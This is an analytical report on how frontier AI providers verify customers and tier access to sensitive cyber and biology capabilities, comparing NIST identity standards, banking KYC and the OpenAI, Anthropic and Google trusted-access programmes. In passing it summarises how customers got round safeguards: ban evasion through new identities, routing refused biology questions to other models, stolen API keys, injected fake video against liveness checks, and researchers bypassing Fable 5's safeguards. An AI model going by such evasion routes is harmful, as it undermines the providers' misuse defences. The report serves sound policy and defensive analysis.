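# Common standards for customer verification and tiered access among frontier AI providers

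## What providers check about their customers, and what common standards would mean

Customer verification is how a company that sells access to an AI model establishes who its customers are and what they may do with the model. Under tiered access, the company opens the model's most sensitive capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, only to customers who pass further checks. The companies that develop the most capable models and sell access to them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are called providers here, and each sets its own rules for these checks. Under common standards, several providers would follow the same rules, or accept decisions made by one of them.

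In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, closed the accounts behind an online platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where the company does not offer its service. Anthropic's filters had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. The operator regained access within days. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed the platform to send biology questions Claude would refuse to other, more permissive models. Anthropic's ban did not bind other providers, though this is not a clear example of an expelled customer moving to a competitor, because the operator had already been using a competitor's model as a fallback before the ban.

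Other cases are also only loose examples of displacement, the movement of a refused or banned customer to another provider. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it had disrupted an actor Anthropic had recently flagged, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Axios didn't give the order of events, and the actor may have used both services at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account.

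### Why providers look at the customer as well as the request

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The leading providers run their models on computers they control, so customers never hold a copy. People use the models through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. An account ties those requests to a name and a means of payment. API customers also get secret keys, which work for anyone who holds them. Anthropic found that a French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign in 2026 against European political parties and related organisations using only keys stolen from other customers. Some customers buy access from a reseller, such as a cloud platform, and have no account with the provider. Providers' checks on customers do not cover the use of open-weight models,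 which anyone can download and run.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous work. Providers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also use classifiers, which are separate programs that read prompts and answers, to block what the model might let through, and they monitor for suspicious use across many conversations. A classifier that reads only the text of a request often can't tell legitimate users from malicious ones, because both can send the same text. For example, a security engineer may ask whether a software flaw is exploitable to decide how urgently to repair it, and an attacker would ask the same question. Knowledge that is useful for both protection and harm is called dual-use.

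In one of the 2026 biology cases that Anthropic published, Claude drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The applicants proposed to find the genes that such a virus uses to shut down one of its host's defences, and to confirm that deleting one of those genes weakens the virus in mice. A researcher would need the same knowledge whether they wanted to weaken the virus or to preserve or transfer the function. Claude's classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that no classifier can both enable the benefits and prevent the harms, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

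That conclusion is persuasive about the limits of checking requests, but less reassuring about checking customers. Anthropic itself cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Each could have shown a genuine post and qualifications, and sincerely explained the purpose of the work. Knowing where a customer works, who pays and whether the story fits the institution gives a provider evidence about intent, but doesn't establish it.

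Providers also have a commercial reason to check their customers. Competitors can use distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, to copy capabilities that were expensive to develop without permission from the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation to extract the internal reasoning that OpenAI's models withhold from users. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba ran a campaign from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts that peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. When OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* listed preventing intellectual property theft and linking dangerous prompts to real people among the likely reasons. Many of the same checks serve both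 purposes, but safety is the stronger reason for common standards, because every provider has some interest in keeping people who want to build bioweapons off its rivals' models, and much less in protecting those rivals' trade secrets.

### Four questions inside "verification"

The word "verification" runs together four questions, which need different evidence:

- **Identity:** who is this customer?
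- **Exclusion:** does some rule bar this customer from the service?
- **Entitlement:** should this customer have a particular sensitive capability?
- **Conduct:** what has this customer done since gaining access?

A hypothetical company describes itself as a security consultancy. Its director submits her passport, her face matches the photograph, and the public register lists her as director, so the company passes the identity check. It would still fail on exclusion if the provider learned that a holding company in a country it does not serve owned most of the shares. If the director owned the company outright and applied for a model that will write working attacks on software flaws, but all her contracts were for teaching office staff to recognise fraudulent emails, the company would fail on entitlement, though it could go on using the ordinary model. Even if it did test clients' systems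 and won approval, it would fail on conduct if someone used its account four months later to probe a hospital network whose managers never hired it. An employee might have turned to extortion or a thief might have the key, and in either case the director's passport would still be genuine.

Verifying a customer's identity is cheap. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), which proposes matching the strength of verification to the risk of the content requested, puts established identity services at a one-time cost of under two dollars per user. For moderately risky material, it would require only this identity check, mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. For high-risk material, it would rely on existing certifications in each field that show a person can handle dangerous information responsibly.

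Vetting is the part of verification in which the provider judges whether an identified customer should have a sensitive capability. The judgement depends on what the customer wants to do as well as who they are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore separates a policy on use cases from a policy on users. Under the first, the applicant might submit a statement of intended use for review, much as universities review dual-use experiments. Under the second, the provider checks the user's identity and trustworthiness. A trusted-access programme loosens safeguards or opens a restricted model for vetted customers. Its levels, called tiers, each have their own entry conditions and permitted uses.

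Good credentials don't rule out misconduct. Anthropic found an attacker who claimed that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had also paid them legitimate rewards, of $2,000 and $5,000, for reporting security flaws. The attacker had suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters. A record of paid flaw reports might support an application for a defender's tier.

A provider can answer the conduct question only by observing a customer over time, often across many requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the company looks at patterns of behaviour more than at isolated exchanges. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request was mundane, but together they served to route European goods around export controls to Russian military customers.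 Anthropic combined automated safeguards with human investigation to identify the 832 accounts it banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* that criminals hijack the credentials of customers who have passed the check, so somebody has to watch for abnormal use. A provider that agrees to zero data retention, meaning it does not store a customer's prompts and the model's answers, gives up much of the evidence.

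### Know-your-customer checks in banking

Banks answer a similar set of questions through "know your customer" (KYC) checks, a practice that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces to efforts to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. The bank first identifies the customer from documents and independent records. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) defines as the entity that ultimately owns or controls the customer organisation. Without this step, anyone could hide behind a shell company with a respectable director. The bank then rates the customer's risk based on their business, country and likely transactions. High-risk customers face enhanced due diligence, which may include commissioning intelligence reports on them or their owners. The bank monitors the account for as long as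 it is open and reviews the customer again if a payment doesn't fit their known business.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks entered AI policy through proposals about computing hardware. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, a scheme Microsoft had already proposed. Those customers are few and make very large purchases. The providers discussed here apply KYC to people who use a finished model. These users are far more numerous and varied, and a dangerous one doesn't need to spend much.

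The comparison with banks fails on one important point, because states require banks to know their customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that AI companies set standards for access to frontier models ad hoc and that these standards are fragmented. It asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse is open to those who are excluded.

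### Three kinds of excluded customer

A customer who cannot get access to a model may be in one of three situations, and another provider should infer something different from each.

A provider bans a customer after finding evidence that the customer broke its rules, but the conduct need not be dangerous. Kimmins (2026) reported in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that Anthropic adopted a usage policy in October 2026 aimed at people who repeatedly abuse its chatbot. A provider without such a rule would learn almost nothing about security from a ban for that abuse, but it would learn a good deal from a ban for building missile guidance software, as Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen doing.

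A provider might refuse an applicant access to a sensitive capability simply because the applicant's work doesn't require it or the documents are incomplete. A refusal doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the applicant may remain an ordinary customer in good standing. Treating refused applicants as suspect elsewhere would punish them for asking.

The remaining group is customers barred because of their location or ownership, who may have done nothing wrong. Either the provider or a government can set the rule. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended the models for all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying with an order based on nationality.

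In practice the categories overlap, mostly because people barred by location tend to hide where they are. Anthropic banned two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins for violating its rule on where it offers service, the Supported Regions Policy. Its biological classifier had let most of their work through by design, and the company does not claim that they meant any harm. In another case, a China-based user who drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo system broke both the regional rule and the prohibition on weapons work. A record showing only that each user was banned would put all three in one category. Another provider might reasonably care that the toxin researchers deceived Anthropic, but evading a regional block is weak evidence of intent to cause harm.

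### Three degrees of harmonisation

Providers could bring their checks together to different degrees, and the obstacles grow with the degree.

Shared definitions are the least demanding kind of common standard. Providers agree on what counts as a verified organisation or a ban for cyber misuse, but each still decides whom to serve. This lets one company interpret another's decisions. Even shared definitions would be new in neighbouring areas of AI safety. Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks and scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

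A common minimum is a set of checks that every participating provider applies and any may exceed. The difficulty is deciding how strict to make it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave the twelve policies overall scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Those policies cover much more than customers, and they record commitments, which may differ from practice. Still, the spread suggests that a minimum for customer checks would change little if it matched what all providers already do, and would require most of them to do more if it matched the best current practice.

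Mutual recognition, the furthest-reaching option, means that one provider accepts another's verification or vetting decision without repeating the work. Countries do this with driving licences, although their driving tests differ. Recognition spares honest customers many repeated checks, but it also spreads mistakes. A customer approved in error would gain access to several companies' models, and one banned in error would lose access to them if providers recognised bans too. Without a common minimum standard, customers would also have an incentive to apply wherever the check is easiest and use the result with every other provider.

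Providers can choose a different degree for each of the four questions. For example, the director of the imaginary consultancy might prove her identity once, to a standard that every provider accepts, but still have to apply to each provider separately for access to the model that writes attacks.

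## Identity checks on ordinary customers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already publishes a detailed standard for proving who someone is online, the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). NIST wrote it for federal agencies and companies that check identities, not for AI companies. The guidelines divide an identity check into stages and set minimum performance for many of them. They cover only individual people, not organisations, and don't address whether an identified person is entitled to a service.

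### How a check works

NIST describes three stages of an identity check. The checker collects enough information to single out one person, confirms that the documents and details are genuine, and then confirms that the applicant is the person they describe. A customer doing this from home mainly needs a phone with a camera.

An identity check usually starts with document capture. The applicant photographs a passport, driving licence or other official document, and software examines its layout and security features. If the document has a barcode or machine-readable strip, the software compares it with the printed text. NIST wants applicants to take the picture during the session, which makes it harder to submit an altered image. The software may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. A pass is evidence that the document is genuine, but not that it belongs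 to the applicant.

The applicant then takes a selfie or short video, and the software runs two tests on it. A liveness test looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, mask or screen. Under NIST's limits, it must let through fewer than 7% of impostor attempts. A face match compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. It may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and fail to recognise the right person at most once in 100.

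In a database match, the checker compares the applicant's name, date of birth and document number with the records of the authority that issued the document, or with a commercial source that draws on such records. A match shows that the identity exists but not that it belongs to the applicant, since stolen details would also match.

Each step catches a different fraud. A forger who prints his own photograph on a fake licence passes the liveness test and the face match, since the face is his, so only the document inspection and the database check can expose him. Someone using a stolen passport passes those two checks but fails the face match. No step catches a person who verifies an account honestly and then hands it to somebody else. NIST's list of threats also includes an attacker who poses as an employer to get people to submit their identity documents.

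Generative AI has also made it easier to defeat the camera-based steps. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds fabricated video into the connection between the phone and the checker, bypassing the camera. NIST considers every form of remote checking somewhat vulnerable to these attacks, including video calls with trained staff. It requires checkers to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation, but accepts that live capture and liveness tests won't stop every such attack.

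Organisations need other checks. A business-registry lookup compares the company's legal name, address and registration number with an official register. This confirms that the company exists, but anyone can copy a public register entry, so the checker also needs evidence that the applicant is authorised to act for the company. Many registers list a company's directors but not its ultimate owners. Sanctions screening compares the names of the company and the people behind it with government lists of parties with whom business is prohibited. Common names produce false matches, and the screening can miss names transliterated from other alphabets. A clear result means only that the checker found no listed party under the names it was given. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* mentions checks against registration or tax records and "compliance or risk screening", but gives no details of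 the screening.

### Assurance levels

NIST grades identity checks by identity assurance level (IAL). IAL1 requires one piece of evidence and makes face matching optional. It is meant to stop automated mass enrolment and invented identities. IAL2 requires more evidence and is also meant to stop basic forgery and the use of stolen documents. At IAL3, the applicant meets a trained agent at a controlled site and gives a biometric sample, such as a facial image or fingerprint.

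The evidence is graded too. A student card or company badge is "fair", a physical driving licence is "strong", and a passport with a chip is "superior" because the issuing state has digitally signed the data on it. The passport counts as superior only if the checker verifies that signature, and as strong at most if the checker just photographs it. At IAL2, NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* requires one superior document, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair.

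OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for one physical identity document and sometimes a selfie, and neither names an identity assurance level (IAL) in its instructions. If their software only photographs the document, the evidence meets IAL1 but not IAL2, even with a perfect face match. If the software reads the passport's chip, or the company obtains a second piece of evidence such as a verified phone account, the same customer could reach IAL2. Two providers with almost identical instructions may therefore offer different levels of assurance, and a third provider asked to rely on their results couldn't tell which level each customer had met. A shared definition of a "verified" customer would have to state the level.

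Both companies refuse mobile driving licences, which NIST ranks as superior evidence. This is probably because the ranking depends on the licence's digital signature, which a photograph of a phone screen doesn't contain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI introduced its check on organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that an organisation could unlock advanced models if someone submitted a valid government ID from a country where OpenAI supports its API. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that some organisations might not qualify. The company said it aimed to reduce unsafe use of AI, according to Singh in Business Standard.

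By October 2026 OpenAI had separated its business check from its check on the person, and it asks for one or both depending on the product. Advertisers, for example, need only the business check. The 90-day period no longer appears in the instructions. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who attempts more. Taken literally, this means a freelance developer who has verified one client's organisation can't verify another, whereas under the 2025 rule they could have done so after 90 days.

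A limit of one per person is hard to enforce. If OpenAI compared only document numbers, a developer who had verified with a passport could do so again with a driving licence. Comparing each new face with those of all previous applicants would catch this, but would also produce false matches. NIST allows up to one false match per 1,000 searches of this kind, which could mean 1,000 in a million applications. It also requires a person to review each match before the checker turns anyone away.

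According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company requires a phone number before it issues a customer's first API key. It no longer requires one to open a ChatGPT account. A phone number makes mass sign-ups more expensive but doesn't give the company a verified name. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company also occasionally asks users for government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services.

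Anthropic was still introducing its checks in August 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says customers may see a verification request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. These triggers are broad enough to cover almost any customer. Persona, an outside verification company, collects and holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

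Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* announced that from 8 July 2026 the company might ask holders of free, Pro and Max accounts to confirm their age or identity. The change didn't apply to API customers. In The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, a spokesperson said the requirement affected a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The published triggers are broader, so the spokesperson was describing how Anthropic intended to use the checks at the time, not every case in which it could require them.

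The published requirements are close enough that most of them could be made common without much difficulty:

| | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the check applies | Before access to some products, features, models or programmes | For certain capabilities, integrity checks, and safety or compliance measures |
| Evidence from a person | Physical government photo ID from a supported country; selfie if requested | Physical government photo ID from most countries; live selfie if requested |
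| Evidence from an organisation | Legal name, address, official documents and information about its activities; registration or tax number and proof of the representative's authority if requested | Legal name, address and registration number, plus the representative's ID |
| Digital or mobile ID | Refused | Refused |
| Repeat use of one identity | One account or organisation per person | No limit stated |
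| After a failed check | Existing access continues; no manual override; retry or appeal in some cases | Several attempts, then a request for help from staff |

Passing the check doesn't guarantee access to every product or model. OpenAI warns that approval for one product or organisation may not carry over to another, and that some models need a separate review, as its trusted-access tiers do. If approval doesn't always carry over between one company's products, carrying it over between companies will be harder.

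### Location and ownership rules

Both providers also restrict where customers may use their models. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and may block or suspend accounts that use its API or offer it to others elsewhere. Anthropic requires commercial customers and their users to follow its Supported Regions Policy.

An identity document is poor evidence of location, because people move. For example, OpenAI doesn't support its API in Russia, so it may not accept a Russian passport from an engineer living in Berlin. It does accept residence permits, so a German one might work. A user asked about Russian documents in the OpenAI forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, but the replies didn't settle the matter. To find out where a customer is, a provider has to use signals such as the IP address and the payment card's country, which a determined customer can disguise.

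In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions from location to ownership, barring organisations under the control of jurisdictions where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. The Decoder linked the change to a Financial Times report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that companies use to obtain American technology. A commentator quoted by TRT World called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company.

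The words "directly or indirectly" allow different calculations. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the Beijing company 36% of the software firm, well under the threshold. But the Beijing company can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the software firm's. Anthropic would probably exclude the firm under its wording about control, while a provider that only multiplied the shares would accept it. A common rule would need to specify which method providers should use.

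The rule would also need to specify what evidence of ownership is required. Anthropic's list of what an organisation should have ready doesn't include a record of its shareholders. Anthropic must either rely on what the customer declares or get ownership information elsewhere, which can mean searching a separate register for each company in the chain. This makes the rule easiest to enforce against companies whose ownership is already public.

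### The nationality order of June 2026

An ownership rule doesn't depend on the nationality of individual users. Under Anthropic's rule, a Chinese citizen who works for a French-owned company in Paris can use Claude. The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so complying with it required knowing whether each user was a foreign national.

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the directive after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models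 could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

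More of the usual identity checks wouldn't have solved the problem. The core details that NIST recommends collecting are a name, a date of birth, an address and a government identifier such as a licence number. These don't include nationality, and a driving licence, which both OpenAI and Anthropic accept, often doesn't show it. Even a passport might not have been enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the directive used a legal definition of foreign nationals that excludes lawful US residents as well as citizens, and a French passport doesn't show whether its holder is a lawful US resident.

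Business customers were a larger obstacle. One verified representative may open an account through which hundreds of colleagues use the model, and the provider sees only the organisation's key. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to work out which foreign employees and contractors could access the models, including through internal tools and autonomous agents that pass requests on. An employer may know its workers' nationalities, but the provider generally doesn't. An employer that sells a product built on the model may not know the nationalities of the product's users either.

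These difficulties explain the shutdown on the first evening better than they explain the following two weeks. With more time, Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify that only permitted staff would use the models. That would still have excluded individual subscribers and any product open to the public, and Anthropic would have had to rely on its customers' word to comply with a strict legal order.

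On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the restriction on Mythos 5. A letter quoted by Reddie (2026) removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For the listed organisations, access now depended on the user's employer, and Anthropic could apply this rule by giving access to particular business accounts.

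The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers regained access on 1 July. Mythos 5 had returned for the approved US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. The remedy Anthropic described, which involved no nationality checks, was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on harmless coding work.

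The government could issue a similar order to another provider, though its power to do so is in doubt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long held that remote access to software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

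Providers could prepare for another order by recording every customer's nationality and residence status now. But they would hold sensitive information about millions of people to comply with a rule that may never return, and they still wouldn't know who was using most business accounts. Mutual recognition wouldn't provide the missing information either, because providers can share only what one of them has checked. If OpenAI had accepted Anthropic's identity checks in June, it would have learned that a customer was a real person with a genuine document, but nothing reliable about their nationality.

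### Anonymity and missing documents

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and misconduct at work, and some of them would not do so from an account tied to a passport. Identity checks end anonymous use for anyone who has to pass one. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, does not train models on it, and shares it only with its fraud-prevention partners unless the law compels disclosure. These commitments address the fear of commercial use, but they offer less to a whistleblower or dissident, who may be most afraid of a legal demand or a breach at the verification company. Such users can take more reassurance from the fact that neither company demands ID from everyone, though that reassurance will weaken if providers put more of their models behind the check.

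Other people are willing to identify themselves but can't. NIST names homeless people, people with disabilities and those displaced by natural disasters among the groups who may need help with an identity check. It recommends that checkers provide a trusted referee, a trained person who can consider other evidence, and let someone who knows the applicant vouch for them. At IAL2, a checker may also mail a code to an applicant's confirmed address instead of comparing faces. OpenAI states that nobody can manually override its verification results and that it gives no further details about individual decisions.

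Honest applicants with valid documents also fail. A system that only just met NIST's limits would reject 10% of genuine documents and then fail to match 1% of the remaining applicants to their own photographs, so about 11% would fail on the first attempt. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, on OpenAI's forum, Chenchaohsun described being locked out because of a mismatch in the language the software read from the ID, and asked for another attempt with a passport. *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, by another developer, reports a rejection with no way to retry. Individual complaints don't show how often such failures happen.

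OpenAI says customers who fail its check can keep using whatever they could use before. This is reasonable protection for someone content with the existing models, but it does little for a developer whose product depends on the newest. Today that developer can try another provider. If every provider adopted the same list of accepted documents and left out NIST's provisions for exceptions, a person who failed one company's check would probably fail them all.

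## Vetted access to cyber capabilities

A security researcher who passes an identity check gets the ordinary model, which refuses much of the work that professional testers and criminals both do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run a trusted-access programme for people who need more than the ordinary model allows. All three programmes took their present form between August and October 2026, and the rules are still changing.

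### From pilots to standing programmes

In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, built around GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), restrictions meant to stop attackers had slowed legitimate security work. The company also expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first.

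On 7 April Anthropic limited its new model, Mythos Preview, to a much smaller group of technology and cybersecurity companies that it had picked itself, an arrangement known as Project Glasswing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that no AI company had released a new model this way before. A week later OpenAI released a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But OpenAI also began with vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and promised to widen access later. For a time in June, OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the US administration had approved, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

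The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. In August OpenAI divided its programme, now part of a product suite called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to other Claude models. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. A freelance researcher with a paid personal plan can therefore apply to use Mythos models, which Anthropic had reserved for chosen companies six months earlier.

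OpenAI released its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November to a select group of customers already in the Red tier, and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Red customers still need separate approval to use the model.

### What approval changes in the model

A provider can loosen its safeguards for an approved customer in two ways. It can relax its classifiers for that account alone, because they run outside the model. It can also offer a separately trained model, as OpenAI does, because refusals learned in training are harder to switch off for one account.

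OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different levels of access. A user asked for a demonstration exploit (a working attack) for a published flaw in the web framework React. On an ordinary account, OpenAI's safeguards flagged the request, or the model offered a harmless alternative such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and instructions for running it, but declined a follow-up request to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model, built the attack and used it to break into a test service.

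OpenAI later measured this gap for the Blue and Red tiers. It wrote a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, and counted how often each model completed them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access completed 1.5%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2.0%.
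- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older specialised model, completed 57.3%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

Blue approval therefore made almost no difference for offensive work, and nearly all the risk and benefit came with Red approval. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because OpenAI chose requests that its general model was likely to refuse.

Blue approval also doesn't cover every model. According to OpenAI, a Blue member gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards for everyone without Red. A Blue member gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models only inside an organisation that has Red approval. Another company that learned only that someone had "Daybreak access" would therefore know little about what OpenAI had approved them to do.

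At first, the specialised models differed from general ones mainly in refusing fewer requests. OpenAI did not expect the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, but later updated it to be both more permissive and more capable. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the general model GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, though Riley notes that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. An organisation denied access to GPT-6 Cyber may therefore lose some capability as well as convenience.

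Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models according to the customer's tier, and warns that approved users may still have some requests refused or blocked. The change applies only to cybersecurity, so a penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses, faces the same biology safeguards as before.

Google gives its partners a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. They can use it inside CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws in code, writes repairs and checks that they work. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with Google's public models, so the programme restricts the model more than the tool.

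After a provider approves an organisation, an administrator usually still has to turn on access. At OpenAI, an organisation's owner enables Daybreak for a particular API project or for a role in the company's workspace, and the user or software then has to select it for the request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* grants access by workspace for API customers and by role for those on its Enterprise plan. On the smaller Team plan, every user gets access at once. These controls let a bank give a dozen testers access without loosening the safeguards for its other employees. The provider can also see which part of the bank a request came from, though not always which person sent it.

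### Applicants and evidence

Anthropic publishes the most detailed rules on the evidence applicants must provide. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals and organisations. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also attest that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, and the evidence depends on the kind of organisation. An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name. It could be an accreditation from a body such as CREST, full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these must meet four conditions:

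- Its business registration is at least a year old.
- It has public information about its testing services.
- At least two of its testers hold certifications in offensive security.
- It can supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A company's own red team, the staff who imitate attackers to test its defences, must show that the company has a serious security programme. Either a current security certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has been paying outsiders to report flaws for at least a year would be enough. The company must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide some evidence of the team's skill. Government red teams face similar rules but do not have to prove that they have a security programme.

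Suppose the earlier example's consultancy now has three certified testers but registered only eight months ago, so it can't use the small-firm route for another four months. If one of its testers finds a flaw in a widely used program and the catalogue credits the firm, it meets the evidence rule immediately. A catalogue credit is easy to check and shows that the firm reported at least one flaw properly, but it is weaker evidence of skill now that AI models can find dozens of flaws. It also doesn't show what the firm does with flaws it doesn't report. Anthropic says that matching one of its descriptions doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer could still turn the firm down.

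The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test these systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic directs most operators of critical infrastructure to Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

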